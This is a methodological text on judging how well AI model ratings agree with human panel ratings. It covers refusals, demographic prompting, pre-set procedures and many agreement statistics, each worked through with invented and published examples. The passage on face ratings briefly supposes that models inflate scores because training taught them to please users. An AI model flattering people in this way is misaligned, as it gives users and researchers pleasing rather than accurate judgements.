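Models sometimes refuse to rate an item or reply with something that isn't a rating. The refused items are rarely a random sample. In *Demographic Prompting Fails to Bridge the Individual Variability Gap*, Ashcraft, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2025) had to skip some sexual and violent photographs that violated GPT-4o's content policies. Those are probably among the pictures people react to most strongly, so the correlation for the remaining photographs describes only the milder part of the collection.

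Researchers should record a refusal as a missing rating, not as a number. In the five-clip example, the model's correlation with the panel is 0.95. Suppose the model refuses to rate clip E, the saddest. Leaving the clip out gives 0.97, but if the software records the refusal as 0, the correlation falls to 0.18. The 0.97 is also somewhat misleading, because it doesn't show that the model didn't rate the clip that most needs a warning. A study should report how many items the model refused and how the panel rated them.

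Dillion and colleagues reran each unusable answer once and treated it as missing if the rerun also failed. Even so, one model, Qwen3 32B, gave usable answers to one type of prompt for only 81 of 144 scenarios. They therefore repeated their comparison of prompts using only the scenarios for which every prompt had produced a usable answer. Otherwise, a prompt could look good merely because it had failed on the hard scenarios.

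### Demographic profiles

Some researchers try to make a model's ratings more varied by telling it whom to imitate. For each of 78 participants in an earlier study of emotional photographs, Ashcraft and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's age, sex, politics, ethnicity, education and income, along with an invented name. The model then rated the pictures that person had rated. Averaged over participants, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.80. For individuals, the median correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.44 for arousal.

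Most people find the same pictures pleasant, whatever their age or income, so even the 0.71 doesn't show that the profiles helped. The profiles made GPT-4o's ratings only slightly more varied, and the simulated participants still resembled one another far more than the real ones did.

Profiles can still affect how a model orders items. When Maier and colleagues removed them, Gemini's correlation with people fell from 0.74 to 0.41, because it rated nearly every product 4 or 5. The distribution of its ratings became more realistic, since people had also mostly chosen 4 or 5. A researcher who looked only at the distribution would have picked the prompt that ranked products less accurately.

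In June 2026, Dillion and colleagues compared using profiles with directly asking the model what share of people would choose each answer. They used 36 questions from the family survey, which covers 32 countries, and 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans. The table shows the share of answers that would have to move to a different point on the scale to match the human distribution, so lower is better.

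| Method | Llama 3.3 70B, family survey | GPT-4.1, family survey | GPT-5, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question 500 times | 55% | 52% | 54% |
| Demographic profiles | 37% | – | – |
| Estimated average and spread | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Estimated share for each answer | 24% | 13% | 27% |

Asking the same question 500 times was the worst method for all three models, because a model's answers vary much less than people's. Adding profiles helped, but asking a single direct question worked better and cost far less. Llama's imitations of individual participants correlated with their real answers at only 0.28.

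The direct question doesn't suit every model. Qwen did badly when asked for shares, but better when asked for an average and a measure of spread. A model can also have good overall figures without accurately predicting which scenarios divide people. GPT-5's estimates of the spread had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual spread.

### Settling the method in advance

Each of these choices gives a researcher another chance to find a higher correlation. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, with a true correlation of 0.70, and chance independently moves each observed correlation by about 0.03. The highest of the 20 observed correlations will then be about 0.76 on average, and a researcher who reports only that prompt will overstate the agreement.

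The simplest protection is to write down the whole procedure before looking at the human ratings. This includes the exact model version, the full prompt, the number and order of items in it, the scale, the temperature and the number of repetitions. It also includes whether the model reasons first, how its output becomes a number and how refusals are handled. For pictures, the size also matters. Ashcraft and colleagues, for example, used versions only 150 pixels wide with GPT-4o.

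A researcher who tunes the prompt against the panel's ratings needs held-out items that play no part in the tuning. With 150 items, the researcher could try out prompts on 50 chosen at random, then run the best one once on the other 100 and report that result. Choosing anchor statements and correcting the model's signed bias also count as tuning. Items that are rewordings of each other should go in the same set, or the held-out items won't really be new.

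Vera Pichardo's anchors recovered the intended rating in 88 per cent of the 17 cases used to develop them, but in only 65 to 67 per cent of a wider set of 69. The wider set covered eight topics instead of three, so some of the drop may come from harder material rather than from tuning the anchors to the original cases. Either way, anyone who relied on the 88 per cent figure when planning to use the method on a new topic would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

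## Choosing a measure of agreement

Researchers can compare AI and human ratings in many ways. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, list eight measures from earlier studies of AI raters, three of them correlations. The model that scores best can depend on which of these measures is used, so researchers should choose one that fits their claim before they see any results.

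The following invented example shows how far measures of agreement can differ. A panel and three models rate seven film clips for sadness on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Clip | Panel's mean | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 5.75 | 8 |

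Model A adds 2 to every panel mean. Model B moves every panel mean three quarters of the way to 5, an extreme case of compression. Model C puts three pairs of neighbouring clips in the wrong order but is never off by more than one point.

Model C has the lowest correlation with the panel, but its ratings are the closest to the panel's. Pearson's r is 0.89 for model C and 1 for models A and B. On average, model C's ratings differ from the panel's by 0.86 points, compared with 2 points for model A and 1.29 for model B.

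### Rank correlations and ties

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of ratings. The lowest-rated item in each column gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Without ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$ and $n$ is the number of items. Model C puts six of the seven clips one rank away from their place in the panel's order, so ρ is 1 − 36/336, or 0.89.

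Kendall's τ compares the items two at a time. Seven clips make 21 pairs. Model C puts 18 of them in the same order as the panel and 3 in the opposite order, so τ is (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71. Spearman's ρ for the same ratings is 0.89, so a τ from one study is not comparable with a ρ from another.

Both coefficients are 1 for models A and B. They depend only on the order of the ratings, so they would stay at 1 however much a model increased or reduced the differences between the clips' ratings, provided the order stayed the same. They therefore support only the claim that a model orders items as the panel does.

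Ties complicate both measures. For Spearman's ρ, tied items share the average of their ranks, and the researcher applies Pearson's formula to the result. For Kendall's τ, the usual version is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_h)(N - T_m)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite order, $N$ is the number of all pairs, and $T_h$ and $T_m$ are the numbers of pairs that tie in the panel's and in the model's ratings.

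Suppose model B could write only whole numbers and gave 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. It would still put no pair in the wrong order, but five pairs would now tie. Spearman's ρ would fall from 1 to 0.94 and τ-b to 0.87.

Real studies often have many more ties. If a model rates 100 items in whole numbers from 1 to 5, at least 950 of the 4,950 pairs must tie. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Correlation* that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle so many ties. Most of the ties come from the model's whole-number ratings, because a panel's means can take many values and seldom tie. Using the model's probability-weighted average instead avoids nearly all of them.

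### Average error and signed bias

The simplest measures of agreement in value are averages of the differences between the two columns. The mean absolute error leaves out the direction of each difference, while the signed bias keeps it:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i| \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - h_i)$$

As before, $h_i$ is the panel's mean for item $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's rating. Both results are in points on the rating scale, so a reader can judge whether they matter. An error of 2 points on a 0–10 scale is as serious as one of 20 points on a 0–100 scale.

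The signed bias is +2 for model A and 0 for the other two. Model B's zero is misleading on its own, because the model rates the least sad clip 2.25 points too high and the saddest 2.25 points too low. These errors cancel out in the signed bias but not in the mean absolute error.

A low mean absolute error doesn't show that a model can tell items apart, however. A program that answered 5 for every clip would have an error of 1.71, which is better than model A's 2, although its answers contain no information about the clips. Researchers should therefore report a correlation next to the error. (For the program that always answers 5, Pearson's r is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.)

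Noise in the panel also adds to the error. In the earlier example of a perfect model and a small panel, the model was off by 0.8 points on average, purely because of who happened to be on the panel.

### The Bland-Altman plot

An average error doesn't show how large the individual errors can get. Bland and Altman recommend a plot with one point for each item. The horizontal position is the average of the two ratings, and the height is the difference between them. The plot would look quite different for each of the three models:

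- For model A, all the points lie on a flat line at +2.
- For model B, they fall in a straight line from +2.25 on the left to −2.25 on the right.
- For model C, they scatter between −1 and +1 without a trend.

The horizontal axis shows the average of the two ratings rather than either rating alone. Each rating is part of the difference, so plotting the differences against one of them would tend to show a trend even where none exists.

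To summarise the plot, Bland and Altman calculate limits of agreement, which should contain about 95 per cent of the differences:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\, s_d$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, or signed bias, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. For model C, $s_d$ is 1, so the limits are −1.96 and +1.96. The 95 per cent figure depends on the differences being normally distributed, which a researcher can check with a histogram.

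Bland and Altman's two breathing meters differed by only 2.1 litres a minute on average, but the limits of agreement were −80 and +76. Although the readings were highly correlated, Bland and Altman considered differences this large unacceptable for treating patients. In another of their examples, two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood had limits of −2.0 and +2.8 percentage points, which they thought narrow enough for one method to replace the other.

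The limits can mislead when the differences follow a trend. Model B's errors are completely predictable and close to zero in the middle of the scale, but its limits of −3.2 and +3.2 suggest large random errors. When differences grow in proportion to the measurement, Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms first. Logarithms don't help with compression towards the middle of a rating scale, so in that case it is better to show the plot and describe the slope. A slight downward slope can also come from the panel, because chance errors spread its item means further apart than the population's.

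Averaging repeated measurements narrows the limits of agreement. When Bland and Altman averaged two readings from each meter, the standard deviation of the differences fell from 38.8 to 33.2. Correcting for the averaging brought it back up to 37.7. A researcher who averages ten runs of a model in the study, but plans to run it once per item afterwards, should calculate the limits from single runs.

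### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient combines correlation and agreement in value in one number. Lin presented it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) as a measure of how closely pairs of readings follow the 45-degree line, on which both readings are the same. The formula, as in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, is

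$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar{h} - \bar{m})^2}$$

The two columns have averages $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ and variances $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$. Their covariance, $s_{hm}$, is the average of the products in the numerator of Pearson's formula.

The panel's ratings have a variance of 4. Model A's ratings have the same variance and a covariance of 4 with the panel's, but their average is 2 points higher, so Lin's coefficient is 8 / (4 + 4 + 4), or 0.67. Model B has the same average as the panel, but its variance is only 0.25 and its covariance with the panel is 1, so its coefficient is 2 / 4.25, or 0.47. Model C has the same average and variance as the panel, so its coefficient equals its correlation, 0.89.

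These figures use variances calculated by dividing by the number of items. The program Penn State provides divides by one less than that, which would give 0.70 for model A. With a hundred items the difference would be negligible.

Lin's coefficient is also Pearson's r multiplied by a second factor, which is 1 when the two columns have the same average and variance and is lower otherwise. The statistics program MedCalc labels r "precision" and the second factor "accuracy". Models A and B both have a precision of 1, with accuracies of 0.67 and 0.47 respectively. Model C has a precision of 0.89 and an accuracy of 1.

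Reporting both factors is more useful than reporting Lin's coefficient alone, because a model with high precision and low accuracy may be easy to correct. Subtracting 2 from all of model A's ratings would make them match the panel's exactly. No simple correction would remove model C's errors.

### Intraclass correlations

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is a family of measures that compare the variation between items with the variation between raters. In *Intraclass Correlations*, Shrout and Fleiss (1979) describe six forms and show that they can differ widely on the same data, from 0.17 to 0.91 when four judges rated six targets.

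Two of the forms are the most relevant to a comparison between a model and a panel. The consistency form, ICC(3,1), leaves out differences between the raters' average levels, while the absolute-agreement form, ICC(2,1), includes them:

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{B - E}{B + (k-1)E}$$

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{B - E}{B + (k-1)E + \frac{k}{n}(J - E)}$$

There are $k$ raters and $n$ items. $B$ measures how much the items' averages differ, $J$ measures how much the raters' averages differ, and $E$ measures the remaining variation.

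In this example, the panel's mean counts as one rater and the model as the other. For model A, the averages of the two ratings for each item run from 3 to 9. Their sample variance is 4.67, which multiplied by two raters gives a $B$ of 9.33. The raters' averages are 5 and 7, with a variance of 2, which multiplied by seven items gives a $J$ of 14. No residual variation remains, so $E$ is 0. The consistency form is then 9.33 / 9.33, or 1, and the absolute-agreement form is 9.33 / (9.33 + 2 × 14 / 7), or 0.70.

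Despite its name, the consistency form works like Pearson's r only if both raters spread their ratings equally. For model B, r is 1 but the consistency form is 0.47. The consistency form can never be higher than r, and a large gap between them is a sign that one rater uses much more of the scale than the other.

Shrout and Fleiss's four judges had very different average ratings. For a single judge, the intraclass correlation was 0.71 in its consistency form and 0.29 in its absolute-agreement form. For the mean of all four judges, the values were 0.91 and 0.62. Shrout and Fleiss complain that researchers often don't report which form they used, and a reader can't interpret the number without knowing that.

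Statisticians have disagreed about whether the consistency form is ever appropriate for raters. Shrout and Fleiss report that Bartko accepted only absolute agreement. They defend the consistency form for studies in which one judge rates everything and the researcher only wants to correlate the ratings with something else, because how high or low the judge rates overall doesn't affect the correlation. An AI rater in a brain-imaging study like Suominen's is used this way. If a researcher mixes model and human ratings, their overall levels matter, and absolute agreement is the right form.

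### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers developed kappa for categories, such as a psychiatrist's diagnoses. It corrects the share of items on which two raters agree, $P_o$, for the share on which they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The basic version of kappa can give absurd results for ratings. Model C is the most accurate of the three models, yet its kappa is 0. It matches the panel exactly on one clip out of seven, which is also the rate expected by chance, since the model and the panel each use every whole number from 2 to 8 once.

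The problem is that plain kappa treats a near miss like any other disagreement. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, therefore introduced a version that gives partial credit:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_i\, q_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater puts in category $i$ and the second puts in category $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is how serious that disagreement is. The first rater puts a share $p_i$ of all items in category $i$, and the second puts a share $q_j$ in category $j$. Linear weights use the distance between the categories, and quadratic weights use its square. Model C's kappa is 0.63 with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights, so a study must state which it used.

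With quadratic weights, weighted kappa is the same as Lin's coefficient. Lin's coefficient is more convenient for panel means because kappa needs categories, so the researcher would have to round each mean to fit one.

Krippendorff's alpha follows a similar idea but works with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

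$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings on a numerical scale, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table, whichever items they belong to. Model A always differs from the panel by 2, so $D_o$ is 4. For the 14 ratings in the two columns, $D_e$ is 10.77, so alpha is 1 − 4 / 10.77, or 0.63.

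As with kappa, the value of alpha depends on how the researcher weights disagreements. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if all differences count equally, 0.82 if only the order of the values counts, and 0.85 if the distances between them count.

The table gives the results of all the measures for the three models.

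| Measure | Model A (2 points too high) | Model B (compressed) | Model C (neighbours swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Signed bias | +2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.00 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Limits of agreement | +2 to +2 | −3.2 to +3.2 | −2.0 to +2.0 |
| Lin's coefficient, or kappa with quadratic weights | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
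| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical scale | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Lin's coefficient, the absolute-agreement ICC and alpha are always close to one another here. Most of the small differences come from corrections for the number of items, which matter when there are only seven.

### Are people and models interchangeable?

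Elangovan and colleagues object to using alpha and kappa for AI raters at all. Statisticians designed these coefficients to check human ratings, assuming that the raters are interchangeable and follow the same instructions. If such raters disagree at random, alpha is low and the researcher learns that something is wrong with the task or instructions. But a model tends to make the same errors every time.

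Model C rates clips 2, 4 and 6 one point too low, which gives it an alpha of 0.90 whatever those clips are about. The errors may be due to chance if the clips have nothing in common, but if they are the three clips about the death of an animal, the model probably underrates that kind of sadness and will do so again.

Elangovan and colleagues also show that an overall coefficient can make a model look as good as people. They used sentence pairs for which five people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the majority's answers and those of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They then divided the pairs by how much the people had agreed.

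| Sentence pairs | Alpha among people | Alpha between the majority and the model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. Alpha among the five people has to be 1 for pairs on which they all agreed, and a sixth person would probably not have matched them every time. On the other pairs the model has an advantage, because it is compared with the majority, which is less noisy than one person. Still, the model gave a different answer on 11 per cent of the unanimous pairs. These are probably real mistakes, which the overall figure of 0.72 doesn't show.

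There are still good reasons to use these coefficients. Krippendorff recommends alpha for "measuring instruments" as well as for people. A researcher can also use the coefficients to test whether raters are interchangeable. Shrout and Fleiss describe the absolute-agreement ICC as a way of asking whether judges are interchangeable, and a low value suggests that they are not. Some systematic errors lower the coefficients, as the results for models A and B show. The correction for chance also helps, because without it a model could score well by giving every item the most common rating.

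The coefficients are therefore reasonable summaries of how closely a model matches people, if researchers also check for systematic errors. An easy way is to calculate the signed bias for each type of item. Researchers also should not pool the model with the human raters. In a table with ten people and one model, 45 of the 55 pairs of raters are two people, so a single alpha for all 11 would mostly describe how well the people agree with one another.

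### Two studies with several measures

*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of measure can matter with real ratings. A model summarised more than 13,000 employee comments in 70 summaries of three themes each. People and five models then rated from 1 to 3 how well each theme's name, description and sample quotation fitted together.

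| Model compared with people | Same rating | Kappa | Spearman's ρ | Alpha, ordered scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Most of the high agreement in the first column could have come about by chance. For Claude 2.1, 79 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.41 imply a chance agreement of about 64 per cent. Two raters would reach that level if each ignored the themes' content and gave the same rating to 80 per cent of them.

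Which model is best also depends on the measure. Claude 2.1 and Llama have the highest share of identical ratings, Sonnet has the highest kappa, Llama has the highest Spearman's ρ, and three models tie for the highest alpha. Sonnet's lead on kappa is doubtful, though. The study also reports a version of alpha that treats the ratings as unordered categories, and with two raters this version can't be noticeably higher than kappa. For Titan Express, this alpha is 0.41 and kappa is 0.35, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. For Sonnet, the same alpha is 0.35 and kappa is 0.44, which suggests that the two models' figures were mixed up.

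None of the five measures shows the direction of the errors. Bedemariam and colleagues found that models sometimes rated a theme completely aligned when people had noticed a problem, such as a quotation that didn't fit. The signed bias, which is the average of the model's rating minus the human rating, would have shown whether models generally rated themes higher than people did.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) does report it. Two small models that run on a local computer each rated 300 answers to 100 questions three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people rated the same answers, which came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

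| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Same rating all three times | 97% | 92% |

The correlations are similar, but Llama's error is about 50% larger than Qwen's. Most of the difference seems to come from Llama's much larger signed bias. There is little reason to prefer either model for ranking the answers, but Qwen is clearly better if the scores themselves are needed.

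Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations. The ratings of any two of the nine people correlated at 0.97 on average, which is unusually high for ratings of written answers. Repeating the question wouldn't have raised the correlations much, since the models nearly always gave the same rating again. Llama was more consistent than the other model, but its ratings were further from the human ones.

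The measures disagree about the types of question as well. Each type had 60 answers, and the table shows Qwen's results.

| Type of question | Pearson's r | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.68 | 19.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 17.3 |
| Following instructions | 0.15 | 16.4 |
| Writing | 0.13 | 21.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.13 | 18.3 |

Qwen's correlation was highest for factual questions, but its error there was the second largest. Its error was smallest for following instructions, where the correlation was close to zero. Reporting only one of these measures would have misled readers about where the model could be trusted.

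### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim about the model | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| It puts items in the panel's order | Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ-b | How many pairs tie |
| Its ratings rise and fall in proportion to the panel's | Pearson's r | The correlation ceiling |
| It gives the panel's values | Mean absolute error and limits of agreement, or Lin's coefficient as a single figure | Pearson's r and the signed bias |
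| It rates too high or too low | Signed bias | The bias for each type of item |
| It is interchangeable with a human rater | Absolute-agreement ICC or Krippendorff's alpha | The same coefficient among people |
| It reproduces the spread of opinion | None of these, because it requires comparing whole distributions | – |
| It can replace people in a study | The study's own analysis, repeated with the model's ratings | Whether the conclusion changes |

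Many studies also label their coefficient with a word, using a rule such as "good above 0.75", but these rules differ widely. According to Statistics How To's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, one author calls values of Lin's coefficient above 0.80 excellent, while another calls anything below 0.90 poor. Model C, at 0.89, would be excellent by the first rule and poor by the second.

Even a rule that everyone accepted wouldn't transfer from one task to another, because the same errors produce different coefficients. Model A always rates clips 2 points too high, but its Lin's coefficient is 0.67 for all seven clips and 0.25 for clips 3, 4 and 5, which the panel rated 4, 5 and 6. Kappa depends on how common each rating is. Claude 2.1 agreed with people 79 per cent of the time and got a kappa of 0.41, but the same agreement would have given 0.69 if the people and the model had each used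 all three ratings equally often. Noise also lowers the coefficient, so on a task where the correlation ceiling is 0.70, even a perfect model would be expected to fall short of "good".

Working out the practical effects of the errors is more informative. Based on the panel's means and the ethics committee's cut-off of 6, clips 5, 6 and 7 need warnings. Model A would add two unnecessary warnings, and model B would miss all three necessary ones. Model C, which has the lowest correlation, would classify every clip correctly.

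## How shifted scores, item choice and averaging distort a correlation

A correlation can miss errors that matter, as the seven-clip example showed. It can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement, such as which items the researcher chose or how many ratings they averaged for each one. These problems affect the best-known dispute about AI raters, which is about moral judgements.

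### The dispute over moral judgements

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) showed 16 moral scenarios to GPT-3.5 as examples and had it rate 464 others from five published papers. The acts included yelling at a waiter, stealing a parking space and pulling someone out of the path of a car. On a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), the model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. In the one dataset they broke down by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group.

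Dillion and colleagues were cautious about this result, calling it "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on obvious features of a scenario, such as an intentional act or a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They recommended using models for trying out ideas and draft questions, and for checking results that already rest on human data.

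News reports were less careful. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) said that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. The Canberra Times' *Using AI to shape public policy* took a correlation above 0.93 to mean that human and AI evaluations were "almost identical", and proposed using ChatGPT to help evaluate policies.

A correlation of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the ratings match, or even that any do. If the panel's means have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a model with that correlation still has errors with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points after the best possible correction for level and spread.

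Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) soon responded in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable in various ways. Schröder and colleagues later found much lower correlations on reworded scenarios. Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier research had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, led a study that challenges the use of the correlation itself.

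His team compared the average ratings of 940 people for 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the predictions of GPT-4o and text-davinci-003 (the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used), according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlations were high again, but ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. It rated good and neutral acts more favourably than people did, and bad acts more harshly. One model used nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

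The two studies don't contradict each other, because both found high correlations and only Grizzard's team tested whether the scores themselves matched. The 52 gaps show that disagreement was widespread, but not how serious it was. The university's announcement calls them "clear, meaningful gaps" without giving their size, and with 940 people even a small difference can be statistically significant. The direction of the errors and the small number of different scores are more useful, because they help show which errors a researcher could correct.

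### Errors that a correction can and cannot remove

Some uses need only the order of the items. If the actual values matter, a researcher can use some human ratings to estimate how far the model's scores are shifted or stretched, then correct them. But neither relying on the order nor correcting the scores works when the model gives the same score to acts that people rate differently.

The table shows two invented models that exaggerate. Model D stretches the panel's means by a fifth and adds 0.2. Model E has only three scores.

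| Act | Panel's mean | Model D | Model D, corrected | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a charity | −3 | −3.4 | −3 | −3 |
| Lying to get a day off | −2 | −2.2 | −2 | −3 |
| Taking a different bus | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping a neighbour move | 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Donating a kidney | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |

Subtracting 0.2 from model D's scores and dividing by 1.2 recovers the panel's means exactly. No such rule works for model E, even though its correlation with the panel is 0.98. Model E gives −3 to both stealing from a charity and lying, so any rule must also give the two acts the same corrected score, and the best single score for both is −2.5.

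Clumped scores lower a correlation surprisingly little. Suppose the panel's means are spread evenly over the scale, and a model sorts the items correctly into $k$ equal groups, giving every item in a group the same score. If those scores are evenly spaced, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

With nine groups, r is 0.99, and with three, which might stand for "bad", "neutral" and "good", it is still 0.94. Clumping affects the order of neighbouring items more than it affects r. When a model gives 60 situations only nine different scores, at least 171 of the 1,770 pairs must tie, and more tie if some scores are more common than others. If 15 situations share the lowest score, the model's scores don't show which ten are the worst.

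The comparison with 57 human values is somewhat unfair, because averages over many people can take many more values than single ratings. One person answering in whole numbers from −4 to 4 can give at most nine different scores. The model's probability-weighted average may also separate acts that have the same written score. If it doesn't, the only options are to collect human ratings for the tied items or use another model.

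### Faces in nearly the right order, but rated too high

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) is a clear real example of shifted scores. The study used 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated for attractiveness, from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). Four models rated the faces one at a time on the same scale. The researchers repeated this until each model's averages had an estimated reliability of 0.95.

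| Rater | Average rating | Signed bias | Reliability of a single run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | +1.39 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | +1.51 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | +1.67 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | +2.19 | 0.32 | 41 |

The rank correlation with the panel's means was between 0.74 and 0.76 for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and 0.58 for Grok. Grok's answers varied the most between runs, but averaging 41 runs removed nearly all of this noise, so it can't explain the lower correlation. The intraclass correlation, which measures absolute agreement, was only 0.08 to 0.19 between the models and individual people, compared with 0.27 between two people. Grandas and colleagues therefore accept the models as rough guides to the order of faces, but not as substitutes for human scores.

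Subtracting 1.39 from all of GPT's ratings would correct their average but leave some errors. With age and ethnicity held constant, people rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while GPT rated them only 0.22 points lower. After the correction, GPT would still overrate men by 0.43 points relative to women. A single correction is safe only if the signed bias is similar for every type of item.

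The study also concludes, correctly, that the models used a narrower range of the scale than people did, but its raw figures exaggerate the difference. The standard deviation was 1.57 for people and 0.66 to 0.87 for the models, but much of the human variation comes from people disagreeing about the same face. The study's agreement figures imply that the standard deviation across faces was roughly 0.8 for the average human ratings and 0.5 to 0.7 for the models' averages, so the models' range was only moderately narrower.

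Nobody knows why the models rated the faces so high. Training may have taught them to give answers that please users, or it may have lowered their standard for an "average" face by including many pictures that are badly lit or taken from odd angles. The second explanation would be easy to test with a scale that doesn't mention the average. All five authors work for Qoves, which sells beauty advice and could benefit if general-purpose chatbots seem unreliable.

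### Clusters of similar items

The choice of items can create a high correlation even when a model can't rank similar items. Suppose a researcher picks ten clearly bad acts and ten clearly good ones. Both the panel and the model rate the bad acts at −3 on average and the good acts at +3. Within each group, both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1 but are unrelated, so the model's ratings don't indicate which of the bad acts people consider worst.

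The correlation is nevertheless 0.90. Each rating is the group's average plus the act's own deviation from it. The group averages contribute 3 × 3 = 9 to the covariance, for bad and good acts alike, and the deviations contribute nothing because they are unrelated. Each column has a variance of 10, with 9 from the group averages and 1 from the deviations, so the correlation is 9 / 10.

More generally, if the group averages are $+d$ and $-d$, the standard deviation within the groups is $s$, and the correlation within the groups is $w$, then

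$$r = \frac{d^2 + w s^2}{d^2 + s^2}$$

In the example, this is (9 + w) / 10.

| Correlation within each group | Correlation for all 20 acts |
|---|---|
| −1 (exactly the wrong order) | 0.80 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.00 |

The correlation is 0.80 if the model completely reverses the order within the groups and 1.00 if it gets that order exactly right. A reader might think a model with 0.90 is nearly as good as one with 0.95, although the first captures none of the order within the groups and the second captures a fair amount. Moving the group averages to −1 and +1 would lower the first model's correlation from 0.90 to 0.50 without changing its ability to rank similar acts.

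Using ranks instead of ratings helps only partly. With two groups of ten and no agreement within them, Spearman's ρ would still be about 0.75.

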